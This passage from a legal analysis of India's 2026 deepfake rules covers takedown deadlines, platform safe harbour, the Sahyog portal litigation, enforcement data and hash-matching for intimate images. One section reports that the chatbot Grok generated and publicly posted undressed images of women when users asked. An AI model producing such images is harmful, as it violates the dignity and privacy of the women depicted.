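The clause that obliges platforms to take these steps is badly drafted. Read literally, it covers SGI that lacks a required label but not prohibited SGI, which is more serious. Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a government explainer, treats the clause as covering unlawful SGI as well, which must be what the ministry meant. Six days after the rules took effect, MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) corrected another error, in which the ministry had cited the code of criminal procedure as if it created offences.

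### Which clock can a victim start?

The amendment shortened every important deadline, including those for complaints that have nothing to do with AI.

| What starts the clock | Rule | Before 20 February 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint by the person shown, or someone acting for them, about nudity, sexual content or impersonation | 3(2)(b) | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Court order, or a reasoned notice from an authorised official | 3(1)(d) | 36 hours | 3 hours |
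| Complaint asking the platform to remove most other content that the rules prohibit | 3(2)(a)(i), proviso | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | 3(2)(a)(i) | 15 days | 7 days |

A private victim can trigger any of these deadlines except the three-hour one, which only a judge or an official can trigger. The teacher's best choice is the two-hour complaint, which covers the video because it impersonates her, even though it shows nothing sexual. She does not have to prove that the video harmed her reputation, and a relative can complain for her.

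A platform has two hours to act on an impersonation complaint from the person shown in a video, which is less time than it has to obey a High Court order. The court order tells the platform what to remove, but the complaint leaves it to decide whether the video looks like impersonation. If the complainant says she never made the confession shown in the video, the platform has only her word for it. A politician caught by a genuine hidden camera can file the same complaint, and a moderator will rarely be able to tell the difference in two hours.

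Warikoo's experience with Meta suggests that shorter deadlines alone will not fix the problem, since the 24-hour limit already applied to his complaint. If a platform misses the deadline, the rules give the victim no automatic remedy, but she can go to an appellate committee or to court.

Judges have been slow to adopt the new limits. The July 2026 order for Abhishek Sharma still allowed the old 36 hours. A platform that met the court's deadline would hardly be at fault, so victims' lawyers should ask for a three-hour deadline.

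### Are the duties realistic?

Critics mostly object to the method rather than the aim. In its comments on the draft, WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence, welcomed the government's wish to address synthetic content. In the FAQ, the ministry justifies the rules by how quickly AI has made fakes realistic, and lists harms including impersonation and fraud, intimate images, child abuse material, and misinformation that threatens public order. It also accepts that synthetic media can be useful, which is why the rules require labels for most of it instead of banning it.

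Nanda's main concern is over-removal. A platform that receives a notice at 11 p.m. must act by 2 a.m., so it needs staff on duty at all hours or software that acts without them. He argues that automated tools handle satire and context badly, especially in India's many languages, and that platforms will remove doubtful posts to stay safe. The incentives support his argument, because a platform risks its safe harbour by leaving an unlawful fake online, while the rules expressly provide that removing content in compliance with them does not endanger that protection, and the person whose lawful post is removed has much less leverage.

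Detection errors also matter more at scale than a tool's accuracy suggests. Suppose a network receives ten million uploads a day, of which 1% are synthetic, and its detector is right 95% of the time about both real and synthetic content. It would catch 95,000 of the 100,000 synthetic uploads but also flag 495,000 genuine ones, so about five in six flags would be wrong. A wrong label would annoy someone posting holiday pictures, but it could discredit genuine footage of police violence. Removing a genuine upload by mistake would be worse than mislabelling it.

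In July 2026, the government said it had approved 13 projects on deepfakes, including one to detect cloned voices in real time, according to IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules, Trains 11 Lakh in Cyber Safety* (2026). The investment is reasonable, but it suggests that the government does not consider existing detection tools good enough, five months after it required platforms to use them.

Smaller companies have a particular grievance because the deadlines and the duties to block, label and embed data apply to intermediaries of any size. Only large networks have to ask for and check declarations. Nanda thinks the cost could keep new companies out of the market. The ministry could reduce that problem by giving small services longer to act on everything except intimate images, where even a day's delay can be devastating.

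The two-hour deadline is easiest to justify for sexual images. A moderator can usually see that a picture is sexual without knowing whether it is real, and removing it by mistake does almost no harm to public debate. The deadline is much harder to justify for a political video, where the whole dispute is about whether the footage is real.

### Compliance since February

Neither the ministry nor the large platforms appear to have published figures on how many uploads users declared as synthetic, how many labels the platforms added, or how often they met the two-hour deadline. The available numbers cover removals of all kinds of content.

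Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that, according to Meta's transparency data, the company restricted 5.44 million items in India between January and June 2026, up from 28,000 in the same months of 2025 and 41,400 in the second half of that year. The increase partly coincides with the new deadlines but also with large youth protests in May, and the figures do not separate deepfakes from other posts.

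Officials sent platforms about 298,000 links to take down between March and July, and states sent 82% of them (Mishra, 2026, *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months*). The Press Information Bureau says that most takedowns over the past two years concerned financial fraud, child abuse material and offences against women and children. Surya and Usmani report that the Software Freedom Law Centre, a digital rights group, found that most of the content taken down after the protests was political. Both claims could be true, since they cover different periods.

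Officials have kept issuing advisories on matters the rules already cover. In October 2026, during further protests, the ministry asked platforms to act quickly on misleading content and to add labels and context (Hindustan Times, *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests*, 2026). In November, officials issued a similar advisory telling streaming services and news sites to take more care in nine areas, including AI-generated content (Hindustan Times, *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals*, 2026).

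Since 2021, large networks have had to explain themselves to users when they remove a post on their own initiative, but not when the government requests the removal. Surya and Usmani describe an Instagram user, Raman Kumar, who posted a video about women from disadvantaged castes and tribes and never learned who had asked for its restriction. In an early December advisory, the ministry asked platforms to share takedown notices with the users affected, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). The request does not cover blocking orders under section 69A of the IT Act, a separate power.

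Platforms may be free to ignore that request. One of the March 2026 drafts would require them to follow the ministry's advisories, and in August an official said the ministry might bring that part into force separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). It does not appear to have done so yet.

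## When does a platform lose its protection from liability?

A platform that breaks the IT Rules risks losing its safe harbour under section 79 of the IT Act. Safe harbour is a defence, so only a judge hearing a case against the platform can decide whether the platform still has it. The government cannot cancel it like a licence, though officials sometimes talk as if it could.

### Section 79, clause by clause

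Under sub-section (1), an intermediary "shall not be liable" for third-party information it hosts or makes available, according to the text in *Base de données sur la législation*, a United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime database. The protection overrides other laws, so a platform can use it against a libel suit or a prosecution for obscenity.

To keep its protection under sub-section (2), an intermediary must either do no more than provide access to a system that carries other people's information, or refrain from starting the transmission, choosing who receives it, or selecting or modifying its contents. In both cases it must also observe due diligence and follow the central government's guidelines, which are the IT Rules. A duty to label deepfakes can therefore affect whether a platform has a defence to a libel suit.

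An intermediary loses its protection under sub-section (3) in two situations. The first is where it conspired in the unlawful act, or aided or induced it. The second is where it has "actual knowledge", or a government agency has notified it, that someone is using material on its system to commit an unlawful act, and it fails to remove the material quickly. It must remove the material "without vitiating the evidence". If the platform deletes the account's records along with the fake confession, the schoolteacher in Bhopal may lose her best chance of finding the uploader.

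A platform that loses safe harbour is in the same position as any other defendant, so the teacher would still have to prove her case against it. In a libel suit, she would have to show that the platform published the video. English judges have held that people who leave someone else's libel on a wall they control can count as its publishers. A platform that knew about the video for weeks is in much the same position, unlike one that never knew about it. A criminal case is harder to prove because section 356 of the BNS also requires a guilty state of mind.

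The protection also does not stop a judge from ordering a platform to remove content. Justice Bansal could order Meta to take down the fake share tips in Warikoo's name without deciding whether Meta had lost its protection.

It is less clear how much protection a platform loses. The clause on knowledge concerns "that material", so a network that ignored a court order about the teacher's video should lose its defence for that video only. But some duties in the IT Rules, such as appointing a compliance officer, do not relate to any particular post. In 2021 the government told the Delhi High Court that Twitter had lost its protection by failing to make such appointments. Twitter made them within weeks, and the court never had to decide whether the company had meanwhile lost its protection for every tweet.

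Section 85 of the IT Act separately makes the people in charge of a company answerable for its offences under that Act, unless they did not know of the offence or took proper care to prevent it. In *Aneeta Hada v. Godfather Travels* (2012), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors cannot use such a provision against a director without also accusing the company. The ruling ended the IT Act case against Avnish Bajaj, whose auction site Baazee.com had carried a listing for an obscene clip of two schoolchildren. Hyderabad police would face the same obstacle if they pursued the head of Meta's Indian business under that Act without also accusing the company.

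### What counts as knowledge?

The leading ruling on section 79 of the IT Act is *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015). The Supreme Court read "actual knowledge" in that section to mean knowledge of a court order, because it was concerned that companies such as Google and Facebook would otherwise have to judge millions of complaints themselves. It added that a court order or a government notification must keep to the grounds in Article 19(2), which include defamation.

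The ruling is clear that a private complaint is not enough to end a platform's protection, but less clear about whether a government notice is. WILMAP's *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India, No. 167/2012*, an entry in a Stanford University database of platform-liability cases, summarises the ruling as allowing content removal only when an adjudicatory body orders it. The government reads the judges' reference to notifications as permission for officials to send notices without going to a court.

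*Shreya Singhal* also casts some doubt on the IT Rules' two-hour deadline for acting on the teacher's complaint. The 2011 version of the rules told platforms to act within 36 hours of an affected person's complaint, and the Supreme Court narrowed that duty in the same way. A platform that ignored the teacher could argue that the present rule is the old one with a shorter deadline. The government's best reply is that the 2011 rule covered anything "disparaging" or "grossly harmful", while the two-hour rule covers only sexual images and impersonation reported by the person shown or on their behalf. A judge would probably accept that reply for nudity, but less readily for a political video that may be genuine. No court appears to have decided the point.

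In *Myspace v. Super Cassettes* (2016), which concerned songs that users had uploaded without the record company's permission, a division bench of the Delhi High Court held that a copyright owner can give a platform actual knowledge without a court order. The owner must identify the particular works and where they are, because knowing in general that users infringe copyright is not enough. The bench relied on a clause of the IT Act that preserves rights under the copyright and patent statutes. Personality rights come from neither statute, so the ruling may not extend to celebrities who present deepfakes as an intellectual property problem.

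### Platforms that do more than carry

The Myspace case also concerned the condition about modifying content. The site converted uploads into a standard format and placed advertisements with them, which a single judge had treated as modification. The division bench disagreed because software did this automatically and Myspace did not choose or change the songs themselves. Almost every social network handles uploads this way, so the opposite ruling would have left few of them with any protection.

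Delhi judges have since disagreed about whether an "active" platform deserves less protection. In a 2018 case over luxury shoes, Justice Prathiba M. Singh considered how involved an online shop was in each sale. In a 2020 dispute between Amazon and Amway, a division bench held that section 79 does not distinguish between active and passive intermediaries. In *Google v. DRS Logistics* (2023), another division bench found that Google takes an active part in its advertising business and cannot rely on section 79 if its sale of trade marks as search keywords infringes them.

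The Google advertising ruling is the most useful of these to people whose faces appear in scams, because many fake endorsements run as paid advertisements. The platform accepts payment for an advertisement and its systems choose who sees it, which closely resembles selecting "the receiver of the transmission". The same argument could apply to a recommended feed, but accepting it there would again remove protection from nearly every network.

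Google's other well-known defeat is less relevant to deepfakes than people tend to assume, because it concerned an earlier version of section 79. Visaka Industries, a maker of building materials, brought a criminal defamation complaint over two articles that someone posted on Google Groups in 2008. Google was the second accused in the case, reported in Supreme Court Cases as *Google India Private Limited v. Visakha Industries and Another* (2019). The Supreme Court refused to end the case, holding that section 79 "prior to its substitution", as quoted in The Wire, did not protect intermediaries from criminal defamation. Parliament replaced the section with the present, wider one after the articles were posted. Mendiratta and Barata, in *Google India Private Ltd v. M/s. Visakha Industries*, therefore confine the findings on liability to claims that arose under the old law.

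The part of the ruling that survives concerns publication. According to SpicyIP's *Avnish Bajaj Redux?* (2019), the ruling means that an intermediary can in some circumstances be a "publisher" in criminal defamation law. The Court left it to a magistrate to decide whether Google was one. Eleven years after the articles appeared, Google had lost only its bid to avoid a trial, but platforms reasonably fear a trial almost as much as a conviction.

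### Two government powers

The IT Act gives officials two ways to get a post removed. Section 69A lets the central government order platforms to block public access, a power the Supreme Court upheld in *Shreya Singhal* because of its limits and procedure. Officials can also notify a platform under section 79(3)(b) that content on its service is unlawful, and rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules specifies who may send that notice.

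| | Section 69A order | Section 79(3)(b) notice |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Sovereignty and integrity, defence, state security, friendly relations with other countries, public order, or incitement to certain offences connected with these | Unlawful acts generally; rule 3(1)(d) names defamation |
| Who decides | A central government secretary, after a committee has examined the request | An authorised official of the central or a state government, including senior police |
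| Hearing | Officials must try to notify the poster or the platform, except in an emergency | None |
| Later check | A review committee | A monthly review by an official of secretary rank |
| If the platform refuses | Up to seven years in prison and a fine | It may lose safe harbour for the material |

The section 69A procedure is less protective in practice than on paper, because the rules keep requests confidential and people often do not learn why a post disappeared. But it at least requires several officials to agree on a written reason.

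Section 69A does not list defamation as a ground for blocking content. The government could use it to block the communal remarks falsely attributed to Akshay Kumar, which threatened public order, but not the teacher's confession. Her only official route that avoids a court is a section 79(3)(b) notice. A senior police officer could send one the same day, citing forgery. An officer who cited defamation would be deciding a question that the ministry left to the courts in 2022.

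### The fight over Sahyog

The home ministry launched Sahyog in 2024 as a single portal through which central agencies and state police could send these notices. The Delhi High Court had called for quicker responses from platforms. X Corp, which owns X, challenged the notices as unlawful in the Karnataka High Court.

SFLC.in, the site of the Software Freedom Law Centre, sets out both sides' arguments. X argued that section 79(3)(b) describes when a defence fails but gives nobody the power to block, so officials who want a post removed must use section 69A or go to court. X also said platforms must choose between harming their users' speech by obeying every notice and risking prosecution by refusing. DigiPub, an association of 92 digital news publishers, joined the case to argue that officials were removing journalists' work without telling them.

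The government replied that the number of Indian internet users had nearly quadrupled since *Shreya Singhal*, and that Parliament had always made safe harbour conditional. It said that officers acted only against unlawful material, and gave as examples posts "defaming the Nation" or "showing the Nation in a poor state". Those examples help X more than the government, because the Constitution allows restrictions on speech to protect people from defamation but does not list a country's image as a ground for restriction.

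Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the petition on 24 September 2025 in a 351-page judgment that called the portal "an instrument of public good", according to The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC's decision upholding Sahyog portal*. He held that only citizens can claim free speech under Article 19, so an American company cannot. He also held that *Shreya Singhal* concerned the 2011 rules and does not govern the 2021 rules. He thought the harm would be done by the time officials had gone through the "rigamarole of procedure" in section 69A.

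During the case, it emerged that an account on X called itself the "Supreme Court of Karnataka", a court that does not exist. X deleted the account within minutes of its exposure, and the judge asked why the company could not act as fast on other notices.

The judge's point about speed is good, and a deepfake victim would agree with it. His treatment of *Shreya Singhal* is harder to defend. SFLC.in objects that Parliament has not amended section 69A or section 79 since 2015, and that the Supreme Court was interpreting the statute as well as the rules. It also objects that the judge did not properly answer DigiPub's members, who are Indian and can claim free speech.

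Justice Nagaprasanna accepted the government's statement that only section 69A allows binding blocking orders, yet he described the Sahyog notices as lawful orders that X had to obey. If X must comply with a notice, it is a blocking order without section 69A's safeguards. If the notice only informs X, the company should be free to disagree and risk being found liable at trial. Section 79 refers to such notices, so Parliament expected officials to send them, but a platform that rejects one has not necessarily broken the law, because a judge might later find the post lawful.

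X appealed to a division bench, and DigiPub also appealed. To rebut the finding that it meant to defy Indian law, X said it had received 29,118 government removal requests between January and June 2025 and complied with 26,641, according to LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of 'Sahyog' portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*.

In February 2026 the comedian Kunal Kamra, who had helped defeat the government's fact-check rule, and the senior advocate Haresh Jagtiani filed their own petitions in the Bombay High Court. They asked the court to dismantle the portal and challenged the October 2025 amendment to rule 3(1)(d). The Wire (2026) quotes their complaint that the scheme allows takedowns on "wholly vague grounds". As Indian citizens, they don't face the nationality objection that defeated X's free-speech argument.

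All four cases are on hold. The central government asked the Supreme Court to take them over, and on 22 July a bench led by Chief Justice Surya Kant stayed them and asked the other parties to respond by 10 August, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The Bombay High Court adjourned its two petitions indefinitely on 11 September, according to Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra's Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*. The Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled on the transfer since.

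The stay pauses the court cases but not the portal, so officials can keep sending notices without any court reviewing them. A single Supreme Court ruling would bind the whole country, which is a fair reason to transfer the cases. But the Court could have transferred them and limited the notices in the meantime, for example to sexual material and fraud.

Courts have been pushing platforms towards the Sahyog portal. In August X asked the Gujarat High Court to modify a direction that it join, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026) reported that in October the Supreme Court said it expected "much more" from the portal than the portal could yet do. Those remarks came in a different case and concerned child abuse material, which is the easiest subject for a fast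 notice because it is illegal in any context. They are therefore a poor guide to how the Court would treat a notice about a political post.

### What the notices remove

The available counts measure different things, and none separates deepfakes from other material. ThePrint's *No platform's ever lost safe harbour despite cases of delayed compliance* (2026) cites a parliamentary committee's March 2026 report that the government had forwarded more than 141,000 links to platforms since launching the portal. The committee also reported that platforms had removed 16,484 items through the portal itself by July 2025. The Wire cites more than 2,300 blocking orders to 19 platforms in the year to October 2025. One order can list many links, so the figures need not conflict.

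Meta restricted about 41,000 items in India in the second half of 2025, nearly triple the number a year earlier, according to *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* (Singh, 2026). Government notices affected journalists, among others. The freelance reporter Sachin Gupta received two notices from X about his posts. One post showed a Hindu activist announcing that he would perform a ritual at an Islamic seminary, and the other showed pilgrims blocking a highway. Police claimed that the highway video promoted violence. Neither post was a deepfake, according to Singh. Gupta's kind of reporting depends on showing people what others have done.

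Gupta said that inspectors had sent both notices, and that senior officers in the two districts told him they knew nothing about them. If inspectors did send them, they were too junior to do so under the rule in force since November 2025. X passed the notices on to him anyway. A platform could refuse such a notice without losing its protection, but it would have to check every sender's rank, and it has little to gain from doing that for a user's post.

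Users can go to court, though few will. In August the Supreme Court told Meta to restore the Facebook and Instagram pages of the AAP's Gujarat branch once the party's objectionable posts were gone (Bakshi, 2026, *Supreme Court Directs Meta To Restore AAP Gujarat's Facebook, Instagram Pages*). A political party can get a case before the Supreme Court much more easily than a freelance reporter can.

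Officials have not needed to carry out the threat behind the notices. The home ministry told the parliamentary committee that it had taken no action against any intermediary, and that when a platform was late, the ministry called a meeting with the platform's representative. ThePrint also reports that between April 2024 and May 2025, X acted on 83 of 355 complaints from Indian users about sensitive adult content (23%) and 40 of 280 about abuse and harassment (14%). The rate for government requests was 91% over a partly overlapping period. Some of the users' complaints were surely unfounded, but a person still seems far more likely to succeed if an official complains for her than if she complains herself.

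### Is the company that makes the fake an intermediary?

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot built by X's parent company xAI, to undress women in photographs. Grok posted many of the resulting images in public replies. On 2 January 2026, MeitY wrote to X demanding a report within 72 hours and warning that the company could lose its safe harbour. Officials later told the Indian press that X had admitted mistakes, blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts.

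In its warning, the ministry assumed that X had safe harbour for Grok's images, which is doubtful. The IT Act defines an intermediary with respect to "any particular electronic records" as someone who receives, stores or transmits a record on behalf of another person, or provides a service with respect to it. X can therefore be an intermediary for a photograph that a user uploads but not for the altered version that Grok posts underneath.

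Section 79 protects a company only for third-party information, and the undressed body did not exist until xAI's model produced it. Modifying content can remove the protection, and generating it goes well beyond that. X could reply that the user chose the photograph and gave the instruction, so Grok was only a service, like an online photo editor. The February 2026 rules support this, since they treat services that help people create synthetic content as intermediaries. But the Act defines an "originator" to include a person who generates a message and to exclude intermediaries, so a company cannot be both for the same image. The Calcutta High Court put ChatGPT on the originator side in May 2026, and the argument is stronger for a chatbot that publishes its answers to the world.

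A company without safe harbour still has to have done something unlawful, and that depends on how its product works.

| What happens | Does section 79 protect the company? | What a claimant would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| A user uploads a fake made elsewhere to a social network | Yes, if it meets the conditions | If protection fails, that the network published the fake |
| A chatbot posts a fake in public when a user asks | Doubtful | That the image is obscene, defamatory or an invasion of privacy |
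| A generator sends a fake only to the user who ordered it | Doubtful | That the company, as well as the user, is responsible for its release |
| A user runs a free model on their own computer | Probably not relevant to the developer | That releasing the software was itself a wrong |

Grok's public replies are the clearest case for liability. The obscenity offences in the IT Act apply to whoever publishes the material, and xAI's own system posted these images. A prosecutor might still struggle to attribute them to someone at the company who had a guilty mind, though that becomes easier for images posted after the ministry's letter.

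The teacher would find it much harder to sue the maker of a video generator. If a colleague paid for the tool, typed the confession and sent the clip to parents, he published it, while the company only delivered a file to him. She might argue that the company was careless to let anyone animate a stranger's face, but no Indian court appears to have accepted such a claim, and the closest ruling is Justice Chagla's for Arijit Singh.

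Some toolmakers would lose protection even if a court treated them as intermediaries. Section 79(3)(a) denies protection to anyone who induces an unlawful act, and an app that advertises its ability to undress women in photographs has invited one. It would lose protection even if it had received no notice and missed no deadline.

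## How well is the law enforced, and for whom?

Indian agencies do not appear to publish any count of deepfake complaints, prosecutions or convictions. Their figures cover all cybercrime or all sexual material, so they give only a rough idea of a deepfake victim's chances of seeing the law enforced.

### From complaint to conviction

The National Crime Records Bureau (NCRB), which compiles police statistics, recorded 101,928 cybercrime cases in 2024, up from 86,420 the year before (Ranjan, 2026, *Cyber fraud reporting system helped save Rs 11K crore since 2021*). Fraud made up 72.6% of the cases and sexual exploitation 3.1%, or about 3,200, according to *Crime in India 2024 Report* (PWOnlyIAS, 2026), a summary for civil-service candidates. The schoolteacher's bribery video might not be in the total, because police cannot register a case for defamation alone.

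The police backlog is larger than a year's new cases. Rau's IAS's *Crime in India 2024*, another study guide, counts more than 120,000 cybercrime cases awaiting investigation and nearly 75,000 more awaiting trial. Goa registered 77 cases in 2024, but police filed charge sheets in only three and courts convicted nobody, according to The Goan's *Poor conviction rate hallmark of Goa cybercrime* (2026). Papasani (2026), in *Zero conviction for cyber criminals in AP*, found no convictions in Andhra Pradesh either, using data that the home ministry gave the Lok Sabha.

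Punjab did better, with a conviction rate of 20.8% in a year when it registered 888 cases, according to The Quint. The NCRB calculates that rate from completed trials, so it does not mean that one report in five led to a conviction.

Victims can also report to the National Cybercrime Reporting Portal, a home ministry website. *Cyber Crimes and Cyber Safety of Women* (2026), a report by the Lok Sabha Committee on the Empowerment of Women, lists 48,475 complaints there in 2024 about sexual material and child abuse. That is about fifteen times the number of sexual exploitation cases in the NCRB figures. The comparison is loose, because several people may report the same video and police may record a case under another heading. Still, many portal complaints clearly never become FIRs. The ministry told the committee that it would start tracking how many do. When the committee asked the ministry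 what data it collected on delays between charge sheet and judgment, the ministry replied that policing is a matter for the states.

The Grievance Appellate Committees received 4,016 appeals between 2023 and 2025. They rejected 1,682 (42%) as outside their remit, and the share was 47% in 2025. Another 291 were pending. The committees disposed of the other 2,043, but the figures do not show how many users won or how many complained of deepfakes. The small number of appeals in a country with hundreds of millions of internet users suggests that few people know the committees exist or expect much from them.

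In an online survey by the home ministry, 83% of 3,849 respondents had heard of the portal. People who answer online surveys are more likely to know about a website than people who rarely go online, and the ministry conceded to the committee that many rural women may not know how to report. No survey of a representative sample of Indian deepfake victims appears to exist, so nobody knows how many do not report.

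### Tracing the uploader

Police need the same log-in and telecom records as a plaintiff to find an anonymous uploader. An uploader can make those records useless with a virtual private network, a SIM card in someone else's name or a rented foreign number.

Limited police capacity is another obstacle. Only an inspector or a more senior officer may investigate offences under the IT Act, though the ministry has proposed extending this power to sub-inspectors. India had 459 dedicated cybercrime police stations as of 2024, according to ThePrint's *Home Ministry's 14C has blocked over Rs 8,031.56 crore in fraud* (2026). The ministry told the committee that police in smaller towns often lack forensic software and training in digital evidence, and that some handle women's complaints without empathy or privacy.

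The IT Rules give platforms 72 hours to answer a lawful request for information. Meta told the committee that it works towards that limit even when the account is anonymous. If the account is outside India, police must first show that it is connected to a crime affecting India. Many other foreign companies answer only requests that arrive under a mutual legal assistance treaty, through which governments collect evidence for each other. These requests can take several months.

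Evidence can be lost during the delay. The rules require platforms to keep removed content and the registration details of closed accounts for 180 days, or longer if a court or an authorised agency requires it. If an investigator first opens the teacher's file in the seventh month, the platform may have lawfully deleted the evidence. A written request in the first week to preserve the data would prevent that.

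### When there is no link to remove

Takedown law depends on a fake having an address, which a video on WhatsApp lacks. Each recipient holds a copy, and encryption prevents WhatsApp from finding the other copies. The administrator of a parents' group can delete the clip for all its members, which is probably the teacher's fastest remedy, but this does not remove copies people have saved or forwarded.

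The IT Rules partly address this by requiring large messaging services to identify the first person in India who sent a message, if a court or the government orders it. The power covers threats to the state and public order, rape, sexually explicit material and child abuse material, so it would help a woman in a pornographic deepfake but not the teacher. WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court in 2021, arguing that complying would break encryption for everyone, and the court does not appear to have decided the case. Even a successful trace may lead only to someone who downloaded the clip elsewhere and was the first to send it on WhatsApp.

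### Proving that a video is fake

Investigators who find a suspect must still prove their case with electronic evidence. Under Section 63 of the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, the evidence law that took effect in July 2024, anyone who relies on a copy of an electronic record must file a two-part certificate, with one part signed by the person in charge of the device and the other by an expert. Both parts record the file's hash value, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it.

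The previous law did not require an expert's signature. Under that law, the Supreme Court held in *Arjun Panditrao Khotkar v. Kailash Kushanrao Gorantyal* (2020) that the certificate was mandatory unless the party produced the original device. If the same exception applies now, the teacher can hand over her phone, possibly for months, or look for an expert. The Act treats examiners approved by the central government under the IT Act as experts, but does not settle whether anyone else may sign.

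The central government has helped set up cyber forensic laboratories in 33 states and territories. The national laboratory in Delhi had handled 12,296 cases by the end of May 2025. That is a small number compared with the backlog, although many cases do not need a laboratory.

A certificate establishes that the copy matches the file on the device, not that the events in the video happened, so a deepfake that nobody has altered since its creation can easily be certified. This helps the teacher, who first needs to prove what people were sharing and can then testify that she never made the confession. The best proof of fabrication would be the maker's source footage or the project files on his computer, so a prompt search of his devices could help her more than a detection tool's percentage score.

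The opposite problem arises when someone dismisses a real recording as AI-generated. In April 2023 Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, then Tamil Nadu's finance minister, said leaked audio clips that embarrassed his party were fabricated. Experts who examined them for the news site Rest of World thought one was genuine. A woman who secretly records a harasser can expect the same defence. Under the new Act, an electronic record from proper custody is primary evidence, meaning the court can treat it as an original, "unless it is disputed". If a bare denial counts as a dispute, every defendant has a reason to deny the recording. Judges should ask for some basis for the denial, such as a missing original or inconsistent metadata, before sending a file to an overloaded laboratory.

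### Mrs X and the returning pictures

Victims of intimate images also face repeated re-uploads of the pictures. The leading Indian case is the Delhi High Court's *Mrs X v. Union of India and Ors* (2023). It concerned real photographs, but re-uploads of a sexual deepfake raise the same problem. According to Mrs X's petition, a man she met online took explicit pictures of her, copied others from her phone and extorted money from her. When she could pay no more, he posted the pictures on pornographic sites and opened a YouTube channel in her name.

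She complained to Google, Microsoft and others, and repeatedly to the national portal, but the pictures stayed up. She went to court in August 2021. Police arrested the man the following March and found more than 83,000 explicit photographs on a laptop. Justice Subramonium Prasad continued with the case after the arrest so that other victims would not have to keep returning to the authorities.

The IT Rules require a platform that receives a complaint about an intimate image to remove "such content". Google and Microsoft took this to mean only the particular link. Justice Prasad held that it means every copy of an image the victim has already reported, so a search engine cannot make her find each new address. He accepted that making companies scan everything in advance could harm free speech, but he did not think that matching images against a reported one counted as this. He also said that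 a search engine would lose its safe harbour for even a minor delay, which is harsh given how many complaints these companies handle.

He told Delhi Police to register such complaints immediately and to assign an officer in each district cyber station to deal with platforms. He also called for a helpline whose staff never blame the victim. Police outside Delhi, such as those in Bhopal, do not have to follow these directions.

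Google and Microsoft appealed, arguing that their search engines could not detect these images without specific links. A division bench of the Delhi High Court sent them back to ask Justice Prasad to review his judgment (*Google LLC v. Mrs X & Ors*, 2024). No outcome of that review appears to be public.

### How matching works, and what it misses

The technology in dispute is hash-matching, in which a platform calculates a code, or hash, for a known image and compares it with the hash of each new upload. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone crops the picture, so platforms also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar after small edits. StopNCII.org, a tool that Meta helped to build, lets an adult create the hash on her own device and share only the hash with participating platforms. X told the Lok Sabha committee that it uses these hashes too.

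Hash matching works as well on an AI-made nude as on a photograph because the software compares images regardless of their origin. But putting the same holiday photo through an undressing app again produces a new image with a new hash. Platforms that do not take part will not check the hashes, and a messaging company cannot compare them with encrypted messages on its servers.

The teacher's video is not intimate, so StopNCII will not accept it. Under the IT Rules, large networks must try to detect exact copies of material they have removed, but only if they removed it under a court order or government notice. A takedown after her own complaint does not trigger that duty, which is a good reason to get a court order even after the first link is gone.

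### The 2025 procedure

In July 2025 a lawyer whose former partner had posted private videos of her went to the Madras High Court, which gave the central government 48 hours to have them removed and blocked, according to SCC Online. The IT ministry (MeitY) acted, but BOOM's *Madras HC Seeks MeitY Steps To Curb Spread Of Non-Consensual Images* reported that the videos resurfaced on 39 websites. The court then asked MeitY to set out what a victim in her position should do. Justice M. Dhandapani closed the case after the ministry filed its answer, according to LiveLaw.

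That answer was a standard operating procedure, which the government published on 11 November 2025. It covers morphed images as well as real ones, according to Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Issues Standard Operating Procedure to Curtail Dissemination of Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery* (2025). A victim can go to the platform, the portal, the police or a One Stop Centre, a government office for women facing violence. The procedure gave platforms 24 hours to remove an image, and the February 2026 rules cut this to two hours. Large networks must also use hash-matching and software that searches for copies.

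Storyboard18 reported that search engines must drop the material from their results and that domain registrars must disable the offending sites within 24 hours. Platforms share hashes with the home ministry's cybercrime centre, which is to keep a national bank of them. The procedure explains the IT Rules but does not amend them, so its force depends on those rules.

The weakest part of the removal procedure is probably the offices that victims are supposed to visit. India has roughly 800 One Stop Centres, about one for every 1.75 million people, and many already lack resources, according to Storyboard18. The portal asks for links and technical details that many users cannot supply. Kazim Rizvi, who runs the policy group The Dialogue, said that platforms could remove lawful material because the duty extends to "similar" content. That risk seems worth taking for nudity. The government does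 not appear to have published figures on how many images the procedure has removed.

### The film star and the student

If a classmate makes a pornographic deepfake of a college student in a small town and posts it in a few WhatsApp groups, the student has stronger rights on paper than most of the celebrities who sue in the Delhi High Court. The obscenity offences apply, platforms have two hours to act, and a judge need not ask whether anyone believed the images were real.

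A celebrity has staff to find the links, lawyers to file within days and an audience for a denial. A suit valued just above the Delhi High Court's ₹2 crore threshold costs about ₹2 lakh in court fees, and a senior advocate can charge more than that for a single appearance. A student targeted by a classmate may not want her parents to know, and a local police officer may ask why she had photographs online. The classmate can ruin her life without posting the deepfake publicly, so she may have no post to report.

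Women who are not public figures sometimes win similar orders. On 18 July 2025 the Delhi High Court heard the case of a woman whose lawyer complained of AI-made nude images. Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav viewed the images, which were submitted in a sealed envelope, and ordered eight accounts and nineteen pornographic sites to take them down. He told the government to block the sites, gave X and Meta fifteen days to identify the account holders, and had the plaintiff's name deleted from the case title. She had filed an ordinary civil suit, not a commercial one, so a privacy claim can move fast when a judge treats it as urgent.

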